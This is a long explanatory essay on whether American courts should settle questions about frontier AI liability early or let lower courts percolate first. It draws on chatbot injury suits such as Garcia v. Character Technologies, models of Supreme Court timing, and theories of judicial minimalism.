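# Should Courts Decide Questions About Frontier AI Early or Wait?

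## Who decides a new legal question, and when

When a new technology harms people, or seems to, the dispute often reaches a court before any legislature has written a rule for it, and a judge must work out how older law applies. American judges now face such questions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them. They must decide, for instance, whether a company owes damages when a user dies after long conversations with a chatbot, and whether the chatbot's words count as speech under the Constitution. Congress has passed no general law on these matters. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) describes judges and juries as defining, case by case, what responsible use of AI is.

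A higher court can take up a new legal question early and settle it for every court below. It can also wait for several lower courts to give their own answers and choose among them later, which lawyers call percolation. Judges control how much they decide as well as when. A narrow ruling governs only facts close to those of the case, while a broad one covers a whole class of products or conduct. A court can rule narrowly on a question early or broadly on it late, though arguments about AI in the courts tend to equate early with broad and late with narrow.

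One new legal question is whether a chatbot is a "product" or a service. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for injuries the defect causes, even if the maker took every care. If the chatbot is a service, the injured person generally has to prove that the company was careless.

### From complaint to trial

A suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what happened and which legal rules the defendant broke. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the suit should end at the start because the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a violation of the law. The judge decides the motion without hearing witnesses or seeing the company's internal records. In federal court, she assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they make the claim plausible.

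The best-known ruling of this kind on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of an app for talking with AI characters after the death of her 14-year-old son. According to her testimony to a Senate committee (Garcia, 2025), she filed her amended complaint on 9 November 2024 and the company moved to dismiss on 24 January 2025. Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May, a little under four months after the motion. Florida's courts take their strict liability rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an unofficial summary of American injury law, which doesn't define "product" and only gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway therefore looked at what other courts had done. They had generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, but a Florida trial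 court had held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product where the claim arose from a defect in the app itself. Conway likewise held that Character Technologies' app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, and not from the ideas or expressions within it.

That ruling bound only the parties to the case. A trial judge's decision is not binding precedent, meaning a past ruling that later courts must follow, though other judges may find it persuasive. In October 2026, OpenAI asked another Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting. It argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

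If the suit survives, each side demands documents from the other and questions witnesses under oath, which is how design records and test results come out. The judge can then rule on the law again through summary judgment, a decision without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. The Lyft ruling came at this stage in 2022, in a suit with a 2019 case number. It too bound only the parties, but the judge had evidence as well as allegations.

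Trials are rare. Federal trial courts closed 355,243 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,462 of them, or about one in 240, ended during trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5. U.S. District Courts*. Excluding a single Florida district that closed 148,428 cases, the figure is about one in 140. The median time from filing for cases that ended during trial was 30.7 months nationally, 24.2 months in the Middle District of Florida, and 36.9 months in the Northern District of California. These counts exclude state courts, which hear most injury suits.

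A jury decides facts, following the judge's instructions on the law, and its verdict does not settle the legal question for other cases. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls this a significant precedent for the thousands of similar suits in the state. The verdict may well affect settlements, but it does not bind other courts, and judges were still deciding whether such features are products.

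When many people sue over the same thing, a court system can assign their suits to one judge for shared pretrial work, called a coordinated proceeding. Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request for one in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which joined twelve suits against OpenAI from four counties. His order of 3 February paused all further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over, which delayed a ruling on the product question. The plaintiffs who requested coordination argued that there was little appellate authority on chatbot injuries and that separate judges might contradict one another. OpenAI supported the request, while two other plaintiffs objected. Coordination saves work and prevents contradiction, but it also leaves one trial judge to answer a question that judges in four counties might have answered separately, and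 percolation depends on having more than one answer to compare.

### Appeals and the Supreme Court

A party who loses by a final decision in a federal trial court may appeal, and the appeals court must hear the case. "Final" normally means that the decision ends the whole suit, so plaintiffs can often appeal a ruling on a new question sooner than defendants can. If a judge holds that a chatbot is not a product and dismisses the whole suit on that ground, the plaintiff can appeal at once. If the judge lets the claim proceed, the defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as the free-speech group FIRE points out in its page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Most defendants then wait, and many settle. *Garcia* settled before the court reached the merits, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026),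 and no appeals court reviewed the product ruling.

An appeals court can sometimes decide a legal question before the case ends. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), the trial judge must first certify that the order turns on a controlling question of law, that there is substantial ground for disagreement about it, and that an early answer may end the suit sooner. The appeals court may still decline to hear the appeal.

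Appeals add roughly a year. In the year to September 2025, the median time from notice of appeal to final order in civil appeals other than prisoners' petitions was 11.5 months, according to U.S. Courts figures, and 13.8 months in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. A suit that went through trial and appeal at median speed would last about three and a half years, long enough for developers to release several generations of AI models.

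An appeals court's decision has far more reach than a trial court's. The country has thirteen federal appeals courts, most of which cover a region called a circuit. The first published decision on a legal question by a three-judge panel binds every federal trial court in the circuit. It generally binds later panels too, until the Supreme Court, a larger bench of the same appeals court or a legislature changes the rule. The rule therefore depends partly on chance, since the first case to arrive may have unusual facts or weak lawyers. Appeals courts in other circuits can decide the same question differently, which creates a circuit split. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 appeals decisions from 2025 that opened or deepened a split and that neither the Supreme Court nor the deciding circuit had set aside by July 2026.

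The Supreme Court can end a split, but it chooses its cases. Its rules reserve certiorari, the discretionary decision to hear a case, for "compelling reasons", the most familiar of which is a conflict on an important matter. In the term that began in October 2024, parties filed 3,856 cases and the justices heard argument in 73. Estimates of the share of the cases it hears that involve conflicts range from about half, in *Which Splits?*, a study of certiorari, to around 70 percent, in commentary cited by the Congressional Research Service. Opponents of review often argue that an issue is not yet ripe, meaning that more lower courts should consider it first, and this argument makes a refusal more likely. *Which Splits?* summarises research by Deborah Beim and Kelly Rader, which found that when the Court resolves a split, it does so within about three years. Some splits are never resolved, and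 one lasted twenty-eight years before the Court took it.

### State law, statutes and the Constitution

The product question is mainly for state courts, not the U.S. Supreme Court, because strict liability is largely common law, the body of rules that judges build up from past decisions, and each state has its own. State courts hear most personal injury cases and have the last word on state law, as U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* explains. Federal judges hear some of these cases, mostly because the parties come from different states, but they must follow the state's highest court or, if it hasn't ruled, predict how it would. Conway was applying Florida law in this way. If a federal appeals court had upheld her, its decision would have bound federal judges applying Florida law only until the Florida Supreme Court took a different view, and Florida's state judges would have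 been free to disregard it.

Nationwide agreement on whether a chatbot is a product would therefore require the states' high courts to reach the same answer one by one, or Congress to pass a law. A state legislature can also decide the question for its own state. A New Jersey bill, described in EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, would classify chatbots as products and impose strict liability on their providers.

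Garcia's suit raised two other kinds of question, and the power to correct a mistake differs for each. The first was statutory, because she also sued under a Florida law against deceptive trade practices. Judges interpret statutes, and a legislature that dislikes the interpretation can amend the wording. The same is true of federal statutes such as Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content supplied by others, except that Congress must make the amendment and the US Supreme Court has the final say on what the statute means. The second question was constitutional. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech and barred every claim. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. A US Supreme Court ruling on this question binds the whole country, and a broad one for the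 companies could defeat injury claims in all fifty states, whatever state courts thought about products. Only a later Supreme Court decision or a constitutional amendment could reverse it.

### Timing and breadth

Whether courts should decide early is therefore three questions, each for a different set of judges. A trial judge chooses whether to rule on the law at the motion to dismiss or after the evidence is in. An appeals court may be able to make an answer binding after a single trial ruling, or only after many. A top court, which in injury law is each state's own, decides when to give the final answer. An early ruling at one level does not lead to early rulings at the others. In Garcia's case, a trial judge ruled within months, but no appeals court ruled.

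Courts at every level make a separate choice about how broadly to rule. Conway's ruling was early and narrow. The defendants had asked her for an equally early but much broader holding that the whole app was a service and outside product law altogether. *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* was late and broad. In that 1976 case, the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders whose injury the maker could have foreseen. Every other state that had faced the issue had already done so, which gave the court decisions to learn from, and it laid down a rule for products generally. The Lyft decision came late in the suit but depended on the particular defect alleged in one app.

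A narrow ruling can also leave harder cases unsettled. Conway's line between defects in an app and expressions within it is clear enough for a missing age check, but much less clear for a sentence that a model composes for one user, because that sentence is both a result of the company's design and a string of words. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, May 2026) reported that Google had argued in a California case that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product claims at all.

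### The case for each course

Those who want early answers emphasize the people who are hurt while the law is unsettled. Litigation is slow and expensive, and Jamison and Chelle note that it burdens the parties to individual disputes with shaping rules for everyone. Meanwhile, companies build on practices that have gone unpunished so far, and two families with the same injury may fare differently because they live in different states. With an early ruling, companies at least know what they must do, and if the ruling is wrong, a legislature has something definite to correct.

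Those who would wait reply that the first judge to meet a technology usually knows least about it. She may have only one product before her and only allegations about how it works. If a higher court turns her answer into a rule for everyone, it spreads any error she made. When several courts try different answers first, the higher court can see how each one worked, and a bad answer does damage only within that court's territory. Many of them also favour judicial minimalism, the view that judges should decide no more than the case before them requires. *Judicial Minimalism in the Lower Courts* describes its usual form as deciding on grounds that are narrow and also shallow, meaning modest reasons without a deep theory of the law. The article recommends this for lower courts but doubts that it suits the Supreme Court.

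Some questions are better decided early and others later, and four tests help to tell them apart. The first is whether more cases would bring independent information. Ten suits about the same chatbot, on the same evidence and before the same judge, may reveal little more than one. The second is whether waiting makes it harder to change course, because companies and users invest expecting a practice to stay lawful, which lawyers call reliance. The third is who could undo a mistaken ruling, and whether they would. According to counts that the Congressional Research Service cites, Congress overruled or wrote into law only 65 federal appeals decisions between 1990 and 1998, while it overrode 104 Supreme Court readings of statutes in roughly the same years. The fourth is whether a narrow ruling would guide anyone outside the case. An engineer can act on a decision that a missing age check is a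 design defect, but can do little with one that leaves open whether the model's own sentences count as a defect.

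## What higher courts learn by waiting

People who want higher courts to wait usually argue that a court decides better after other judges have considered the question. This idea, called percolation, is fairly recent. *Percolation's Value*, a study by law professors Coenen and Davis (2021), reports that until the 1950s the leading handbooks told lawyers that the Supreme Court would take a case as a matter of course when two federal appeals courts disagreed. Lower courts also tried not to disagree. In 1900, the Supreme Court advised judges who doubted their own view to follow a court that had already ruled, so that the law stayed uniform until a higher court settled the question. The term "percolation" entered the Court's published opinions only in 1985. A year later, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the idea might make some sense for "laboratory cultures or seedlings" but made very little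 in law.

Coenen and Davis ask whether a court that is going to decide an issue anyway gains by hearing from several lower courts first. They set aside other reasons to leave an issue alone, such as that it is unimportant or that an election is near. They conclude that the court sometimes gains, but too seldom to justify waiting as a habit.

### Five kinds of information

Lower-court opinions supply arguments, tests and ways of framing a problem. Coenen and Davis call this crowdsourcing, but they object that the Supreme Court gets plenty of it from others as soon as it agrees to hear a case. People who are not parties file written arguments, called amicus briefs, in 98 percent of its cases. The Court receives about 800 of these briefs a term, and scholars and bloggers add their views. Lower-court judges do have the advantage of knowing from experience whether a rule is workable in court,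 which matters most for questions of procedure. Others know more about how a rule will affect policing or hiring. By the same reasoning, judges have no special insight into how a chatbot maker tests its product, though they may well know better than most whether a jury could apply a given definition of a defect.

After several lower courts have ruled, a higher court can also see how a question arises under different facts. A court that builds a general rule out of one case tends to assume that later cases will resemble it. If it had seen only Megan Garcia's suit, it might write a rule for all chatbots with a teenager and a companion app in mind, and that rule would also govern an adult using a coding assistant. Coenen and Davis call correcting this tendency "factual debiasing", and they doubt that it often requires waiting. For waiting to help, the justices would have to study the facts of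 cases that are not before them. Briefs can also describe other situations, and a court that fears being misled by unusual facts can limit its ruling to those facts.

The third benefit Coenen and Davis list is experimentation. When courts adopt different rules, a higher court can compare the results. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to require trial judges to check the reliability of every eyewitness identification made in suggestive circumstances, partly because it feared the burden on trials. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that four federal circuits already had such a rule and had seen "no flood of claims". Coenen and Davis point out that she cited only the four decisions and did not count the claims. They add that justices who decide by text and history have little use for data on consequences, that regions differ in many ways besides their legal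 rules, and that the people subject to such an experiment never agreed to it.

The objection about text and history is weaker in injury law, where state courts make the rules and openly consider their effects. But states are harder to compare when a product is sold nationwide. If a ruling in Florida leads a company to add an age check to its app everywhere, nobody can compare Florida with a state where the app has no check.

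Coenen and Davis give little weight to the chance to see how the public or the legal profession reacts to each answer, because most rulings go unnoticed and pollsters have usually already asked about the issues the public does care about.

The last kind of information is signaling, which comes from how judges rule, regardless of their reasons. In *United States v. Tinklenberg* (2011), the Supreme Court gave strong weight to the fact that every other appeals court had rejected one circuit's reading of the Speedy Trial Act. Who the judge is can also matter. When a judge known for defending property rights rules against a property owner, the owner's claim is probably weak. Coenen and Davis see substitutes for this information too, because an organization can send a similar signal by filing a brief for the side it usually opposes, or by staying out of a case it would normally join.

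Coenen and Davis's general objection, that briefs and commentary supply most of this information anyway, is convincing for arguments and signals but weaker for facts. They concede that an outsider's brief cannot match a judgment on an established factual record. Much of what a court would want to know about an AI product, such as what the company tested or what a safer design would have cost, is in the company's own files, which litigants can demand to see but outsiders writing briefs cannot. But waiting produces such facts only if suits get far enough. Rulings on motions to dismiss would give a higher court opinions on the law but no factual findings about any chatbot.

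### Benefits to the court system

Waiting might also benefit the courts as institutions, even if it never improved a decision. Coenen and Davis weigh four such benefits separately from the informational ones.

One argument for waiting is that the Supreme Court can respond to the work of more lower-court judges, who may then feel that they share in a common enterprise. But the Court always has at least one lower-court decision before it, and usually two, and extra opinions do not make it more attentive. In a survey of the term that began in 1988, only 13 of 36 decisions on statutory questions that had percolated in the lower courts cited lower-court opinions for a point important to the holding. Wayne Logan, a law professor, examined 138 of the Court's search-and-seizure decisions from the 1981 to 2010 terms and found that a justice expressly acknowledged a circuit split in only 17. These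 counts are also relevant to the argument that waiting gives the Court more information, though justices may read opinions that they do not cite.

Waiting may also keep lower-court judges in practice by leaving them hard questions to decide. Coenen and Davis answer that the Supreme Court decides so few cases that lower courts would still have plenty of hard questions even if it took every one of its cases early. Others value percolation because it gives the Court a reason to leave issues to lower courts that can handle them. Coenen and Davis reply that anyone who wants restraint should argue for it directly rather than for a supposed gain in knowledge.

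The fourth benefit is what the law professor Neil Siegel calls reciprocal legitimation. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against recognizing same-sex marriages, and its reasoning seemed to threaten state bans too. Lower courts relied on that decision to strike down state bans, and in 2015 the Court cited their rulings to support its decision that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage. Such a consensus may help the public accept a controversial ruling, but only if people notice that the courts agree and don't notice that the Supreme Court encouraged the agreement. Coenen and Davis doubt that many people follow the Court closely enough for either to matter. The consensus was also weaker evidence about the right answer than it looked, because the lower courts were partly repeating what they thought the Supreme Court believed.

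### A model of when to stop waiting

Coenen and Davis recommend judging percolation issue by issue, but they offer no way to calculate how long a court should wait. Clark and Kastellec (2013) offer one in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*. They treat the question as an optimal-stopping problem, in which a decision-maker must choose when to stop gathering information and act.

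In Clark and Kastellec's model, a new legal question has two possible answers, rule A and rule B. The correct one is the rule the Supreme Court would choose if it had no uncertainty, so the model does not address whether the Court's preferences are good. Lower courts take up the question one at a time, and each has some probability of choosing the wrong rule. That probability can depend on which rule is correct, but Clark and Kastellec assume that it is the same for every court and that earlier rulings do not influence later ones. After each ruling, the Supreme Court either takes the case and sets a rule for the whole country or waits for the next court to rule.

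The Court begins with some belief about which rule is correct and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let p be the probability it gives to A before a ruling, and let e be the error rate, taken here as equal for both rules. After a ruling for A, the new probability is

p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

and after a ruling for B it is

pe / [pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)].

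The Court loses L if it chooses the wrong rule. It loses k for each further ruling it waits for, and a further c each time once the lower courts disagree, because people in different regions then live under different law. If the Court decides now, it picks the likelier rule, and its expected loss is L multiplied by the probability that this rule is wrong. It should decide once that loss is smaller than the loss it expects if it waits, including the losses from waiting itself. The Court therefore adopts A when its belief in A rises above an upper threshold, adopts B when that belief falls below a lower one, and waits in between. To get results, Clark and Kastellec allow at most ten rulings, require the Court to decide at the tenth if it hasn't already, and work backwards through all 512 sequences that can follow a first ruling for A.

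Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Court starts with no view, so p is 0.5, each lower court errs 30 percent of the time, and L is 100. If the first court rules for A, the Court's belief in A rises to 0.7, and its expected loss from adopting A at once would be 30.

Waiting for just one more ruling does not reduce the expected loss. If the next court agrees, which has probability 0.58, belief in A rises to about 0.845 and the expected loss falls to about 15.5. If it disagrees, which has probability 0.42, belief in A returns to 0.5 and the expected loss rises to 50. The probability-weighted average is 30, the same as before. Even after a disagreement, A is as good a choice as B, so the extra ruling never gives the Court a reason to choose differently.

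The Court does better if it is willing to wait for a third ruling. It adopts A if the second court agrees with the first, and otherwise follows the third court. After a third ruling, the Court's belief in the rule with two votes is 0.7 and its expected loss is 30. Agreement contributes 9 to the overall expected loss and disagreement contributes 12.6, for a total of 21.6, which is also the percentage chance that a majority of three such courts is wrong. This total is 8.4 less than the expected loss from deciding at once.

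The Court must weigh that gain against the losses from waiting. It loses k by waiting for the second ruling and, with probability 0.42, another k plus c by waiting for the third. The expected loss is 1.42k + 0.42c, and the plan is worthwhile only if this is below 8.4. If k is 5 and c is 2, the expected loss is about 7.9, so the plan is just worth following, but if both are 5, the loss rises to 9.2 and the plan is no longer worthwhile.

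One of Clark and Kastellec's main results is that waiting is most useful when lower courts are neither very good nor very poor. The same plan, with L still at 100, shows why:

| Error rate of each lower court | Expected loss if the Court decides after one ruling | Expected loss under the patient plan | Gain, before the costs of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 20 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
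| 30% | 30 | 21.6 | 8.4 |
| 45% | 45 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The Court learns little by waiting for more rulings when lower courts seldom err, because the first ruling already provides nearly all the information. It also learns little when lower courts are close to guessing, because further rulings add very little information.

This is a problem for the argument that courts should wait because the first judge to meet a technology knows least about it. If the next few judges know just as little, their rulings add little, and a court that waits for them accepts the harm from delay, k, each time. Waiting would help if later judges knew more, either because earlier suits had brought out evidence or because the technology had become familiar. Clark and Kastellec's model keeps the error rate constant, so it probably understates the value of waiting where courts do learn as they go.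 It also keeps k constant, although reliance can make delay more harmful.

The effect of a disagreement among lower courts depends on when it arises. If the second court disagrees with the first, the two rulings cancel out, and the Supreme Court has good reason to wait. But if five courts in a row have chosen A before a sixth chooses B, and each court has an error rate of 30 percent, the Supreme Court's confidence in A falls only from about 98.6 to 96.7 percent. The expected loss from adopting A is then 3.3, while each further wait adds a loss of k plus c. Clark and Kastellec therefore expect the Court to let early conflicts continue and to resolve late ones immediately, whereas earlier scholars had mostly assumed that a conflict always makes review more likely.

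A larger L makes the Court wait longer, which suggests waiting longest on constitutional questions, where mistakes are hardest to undo. A larger c makes the Court act sooner, but mostly in the middle of a question's life. Early on, the Court is too uncertain to decide for almost any value of c, and later it has little left to learn by waiting.

In an extended version of their model, Clark and Kastellec give the judges political leanings. A ruling that goes against a lower court's own leaning is then stronger evidence than one that follows it. As the Supreme Court sees more rulings for the side it already favours, it needs less persuading and stops waiting sooner.

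### What the record of past splits shows

Clark and Kastellec tested their prediction about timing on data that two other political scientists, Stefanie Lindquist and David Klein, had collected. The data covered cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the Supreme Court said it was resolving a conflict between circuits. These cases yielded 336 histories of legal questions, containing 1,500 appeals court rulings, some from before 1985. On average, 4.5 circuits had ruled before the Supreme Court did. About a quarter of the histories ended at the second ruling, and the three longest had thirteen rulings. The Court took the question immediately in 46 percent of the histories where a conflict arose at the second ruling and in 71 percent of those where it arose at the seventh.

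The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the Court was learning. Few conflicts first arise as late as the seventh ruling, so the 71 percent is based on few cases. A question that six courts have already faced may also be more pressing, and the Court might take it promptly for that reason alone. Coenen and Davis add that one can't tell from an average of 4.5 rulings how much of the delay the Court intended. The data also include only conflicts that the Supreme Court eventually resolved, so they don't show how often waiting led to no answer.

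*Twelve Sisters* (Shauku 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Alabama, covers both resolved and unresolved circuit splits. Its sample is 151 splits in employment discrimination, labor law, search and seizure, and securities law that appeals courts were still discussing at some point between 1998 and 2010. By the end of 2015, 46 had ended. The Supreme Court resolved 39 of them, the circuits came to agree in six, and Congress settled one by amending a statute. The other 105 had lasted 20 years on average, and the oldest dated from 1962.

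Shauku then looked for signs of learning in the 46 splits that ended. He reasoned that a court that was learning would usually act after the issue had matured but before it went stale, which he took to mean two to six years after the split began. Only six resolutions (13 percent) came in that window, while 17 came sooner and 23 came later. The side with more circuits won in 48 percent of the resolutions, and the circuit that had started the disagreement won in 52 percent. Circuits that heard the most cases in a field did not win consistently either. If percolation corrects bias, the justices' ideology should matter less after a longer wait, but it did not seem to. Shauku concluded that percolation is the wrong way to understand these conflicts.

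Shauku's figures on persistence are the most damaging to the case for waiting, because a higher court that never rules makes no use of what it learned. They probably overstate the problem somewhat. More than half of the splits began before 1998 and were included because they were still unresolved, so the sample leaves out splits from the same years that ended quickly. Shauku also says he has no sound way to generalize from his sample to all splits.

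The tests of learning are less decisive. Years are a poor measure of how much information a court has. Most of the splits that ended within two years already had rulings from three or more circuits, and two thirds of all resolutions came after three to seven circuits had ruled, which is roughly the number a court would want if it were trying to learn from them. The 48 percent figure also seems to count evenly divided splits as losses for the majority, although those splits had no majority. Of the 30 resolutions that Shauku lists individually, five appear to have had no majority side, and the majority won 14 of the other 25. Neither result is distinguishable from chance in so small a sample. Lindquist and Klein, with several hundred cases, did find that the justices tended to side with the majority of circuits. But a court that learned from the lower courts' reasoning, rather than counting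 their votes, might properly adopt the minority's view.

*Which Splits?* summarises research by Deborah Beim and Kelly Rader, who found that the Supreme Court is more likely to resolve a circuit split when decisions come in quick succession and the disagreement spreads beyond the two circuits that began it. More decisions give the Court more opinions to learn from, but they also make the conflict more troublesome to leave unresolved, and either reason could explain the finding.

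None of these studies measures whether the Court adopted better rules after a long wait than it did early. That would require an agreed standard for a good rule and a way to account for the likelihood that courts wait longest on the hardest questions. The evidence shows that higher courts often rule after several lower courts have ruled on the same question, but it is much weaker on whether they decide better as a result.

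### When many rulings amount to one

Clark and Kastellec's calculation depends on lower courts judging independently. Suppose every later court in the illustration copies the first. The second ruling is then certain to be for A, so the Supreme Court's belief stays at 0.7 and its expected loss stays at 30. The gain of 8.4 from waiting disappears, and the Supreme Court still loses k.

Partial copying reduces the gain from the patient plan in proportion to how often it happens. Suppose the second court copies the first court's ruling half the time, the higher court cannot tell when, and a third court called on to break a tie still judges for itself. Agreement between the first two courts then raises belief in A to only about 0.75, compared with 0.845 if the second ruling were known to be independent. Informative disagreements occur half as often, and the gain falls by half, to 4.2.

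A higher court that mistakes copied rulings for independent ones can waste time and, worse, become overconfident. On the figures above, it would believe after five rulings for A that A was almost 99 percent likely to be correct. If four of the five were copies, the true figure would still be 70 percent.

Rulings from other circuits influence judges, and some scholars describe a pressure to join an emerging consensus. Clark and Kastellec warn of an information cascade, in which courts set aside their own judgment because earlier courts seem to agree, and so repeat an early mistake. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway drew on the Lyft decision. If later judges follow her mainly because she has already ruled, a count of their decisions will overstate how many judges have thought the question through.

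The same pressure makes a considered disagreement more informative. Shauku reports an earlier finding by Lindquist that the Supreme Court was almost twice as likely to uphold a circuit that knowingly departed from the others as one that did so unaware of their rulings. A judge who knows the consensus and rejects it has presumably found something wrong with it.

Procedure can reduce the number of opinions even when every judge thinks independently. Multidistrict litigation, the federal version of a coordinated proceeding, brings suits from around the country before one judge. Coenen and Davis cite a 2018 estimate that about 40 percent of federal civil cases go through it. Two legal scholars, Andrew Bradt and Zachary Clopton, call it "an antipercolation device" when courts use it for disputes over public law. Most multidistrict cases involve private claims, and the description also fits injury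 suits whenever the judge rules on a legal question they share. California's coordinated proceeding on ChatGPT has a similar effect within one state.

Clustering has a similar effect. The first published appeals decision generally binds its circuit, so fifty suits filed in one circuit may produce fewer appellate opinions than five suits spread over five circuits, which could produce one each. If plaintiffs bring most AI cases in a few places, such as where developers have their headquarters, the number of suits will be a poor guide to how many independent answers a higher court can expect.

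Suits in different courts may also share lawyers, expert witnesses and documents, especially when they concern the same model. Judges who all receive the same mistaken account of how that model works can reason independently and still make the same error. A higher court would then learn more from a suit about a different developer's product, with new evidence, than from several more rulings on the first model.

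State appeals courts are the most likely to give independent opinions on the product question, because no state's courts have to follow another's. They can do so only if plaintiffs sue in many states and enough of those suits stay out of federal court and reach an appeal before the parties settle.

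## Why judges favour narrow rulings on new technology

A court that has to decide a case now can still rule narrowly. American judges often do so when they meet a new technology, and they usually defend it with some version of judicial minimalism. Judges ruled narrowly before there was a theory of minimalism. Judge Diane Sykes (2015) argues that the founding generation did not need one, because the common law as judges then practised it was already "essentially minimalist".

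### From Bickel to Sunstein

*Judicial Minimalism in the Lower Courts* distinguishes three views called judicial minimalism. James Bradley Thayer, a nineteenth-century law professor, thought judges should strike down a law only when it was clearly unconstitutional. Alexander Bickel thought the Supreme Court should sometimes avoid deciding a case. Cass Sunstein thinks judges should decide the case but keep the ruling narrow and shallow.

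In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), Bickel argued that the Supreme Court can respond to a challenge to a law by striking it down, upholding it or doing neither. Upholding a law lends it the Court's authority, even if the justices consider it unwise and merely permissible. Bickel therefore wanted the Court to use procedural grounds to avoid deciding some disputes, an approach he called the "passive virtues". According to Devins, in *The Democracy-Forcing Constitution* (1999), the aim was to delay rulings until some time after a law passed, and so avoid damaging conflicts with elected government. Gerald Gunther, another constitutional scholar, mocked the result as a 100 percent insistence on principle "20% of the time".

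Sunstein's *One Case at a Time* (1999), which Devins was reviewing, is about how the Court should write its opinions and covers only briefly when it should decline to decide. Judges who disagree about the deepest issues can still agree on a result if the reasons they give are shallow. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement".

A judge can follow one of these views while rejecting another. If she strikes down a statute for reasons that apply only to the plaintiff before her, Sunstein may approve, but Thayer probably would not. *Reckless Caution*, a critique of minimalism, concludes from such contradictions that minimalism is incoherent and gives judges no real guidance. That seems too strong for Sunstein's version, which rests on claims about costs, errors and democracy that can each be right or wrong independently.

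### Costs, errors and democratic choice

Sunstein claims first that narrow and shallow rulings take less effort to make. Nine judges can agree that a particular search was reasonable without agreeing on a theory of privacy. In *Beyond Judicial Minimalism*, Sunstein (2013) accepts that small steps can still increase the total work and expense of deciding cases. If the Court leaves a question open, other judges must work on it, and the parties before them must pay lawyers to argue about it.

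Coan (2012), in *Judicial Capacity and the Substance of Constitutional Law*, estimates that the Supreme Court could decide at most 150 to 200 cases a term with full briefing, argument and written reasons. The limit comes partly from professional standards, since the justices could decide many more cases if they took less care. They also want federal law to be reasonably uniform, and a vague standard on a question that arises constantly would produce more conflicting lower-court rulings than they could resolve. Coan therefore expects the Court to adopt categorical rules on such questions or to defer to elected officials. *Riley v. California* (2014) fits his account. Police arrest people with phones every day, and the Court held that they generally need a warrant before searching one. The pressure is weaker in injury law, where fifty state court systems share the cases.

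Sunstein's second claim is that narrow rulings make mistakes rarer and less damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred later cases raise the same question and that any judge who answers it has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If the first court sets a binding rule, there is a 30 percent chance that all hundred cases come out wrong. If it rules narrowly and a hundred judges answer independently, about thirty cases will come out wrong, and almost certainly between fifteen and forty-five. The expected number of errors is thirty either way, so the narrow ruling removes the risk of a disaster but doesn't make errors rarer.

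Narrow rulings make errors rarer only if later judges do better than the first. If later judges learn from experience and err in 15 percent of a hundred later cases, the expected number of errors falls to fifteen. Sunstein worries about the opposite situation, in which a narrow ruling leaves the decision to fallible people. If the later judges are busier or less expert and err 40 percent of the time, the expected number of errors is forty.

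The comparison also depends on whether anyone would correct a bad broad ruling. If a legislature or higher court would notice a bad general rule and replace it with the right one after twenty cases, the broad ruling would cause only six expected errors (30 percent of twenty). A bad general rule is easier to notice than thirty scattered mistakes. The case for narrowness is therefore strongest when nobody is likely to correct a broad ruling.

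The third claim, which Sunstein considers the most important, is about democracy. A broad constitutional ruling takes choices away from legislatures, while a narrow one leaves them room to keep debating. For example, he wanted the Court to let states try different laws on physician-assisted suicide. Devins objects that Sunstein values deliberation so highly that he praised the Court for striking down some affirmative action programs, even though he thought such programs constitutional. Devins also thinks the Court should eventually rule on basic questions of value instead of leaving them to elected officials permanently. Sunstein accepts that a broad ruling can sometimes serve democratic values.

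The democratic argument has much less force for common law questions. If a state's high court holds that every chatbot is a product, the legislature can change the rule with an ordinary statute, and lawmakers may find a clear rule easier to revise than a series of narrow decisions. But a broad First Amendment ruling takes options away from legislatures, so Sunstein's argument applies far better there.

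Narrow rulings also make the law less predictable, a drawback Sunstein acknowledges. He compares the dispute over minimalism to an older one between rules, such as a fixed speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. People can plan around a rule before they act, but often learn what a standard requires only after a judge applies it to them.

### The Supreme Court on new technology

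In *Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996), the Supreme Court considered three federal provisions on indecent programs on cable television. Lawyers variously compared cable operators to broadcasters, newspaper editors and telephone companies, and each comparison implied a different First Amendment test. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, thought it "unwise and unnecessary definitively to pick one analogy" while the technology and the industry were changing. He asked instead whether each provision dealt with an important problem without restricting speech more than necessary. The Court upheld one provision and struck down two.

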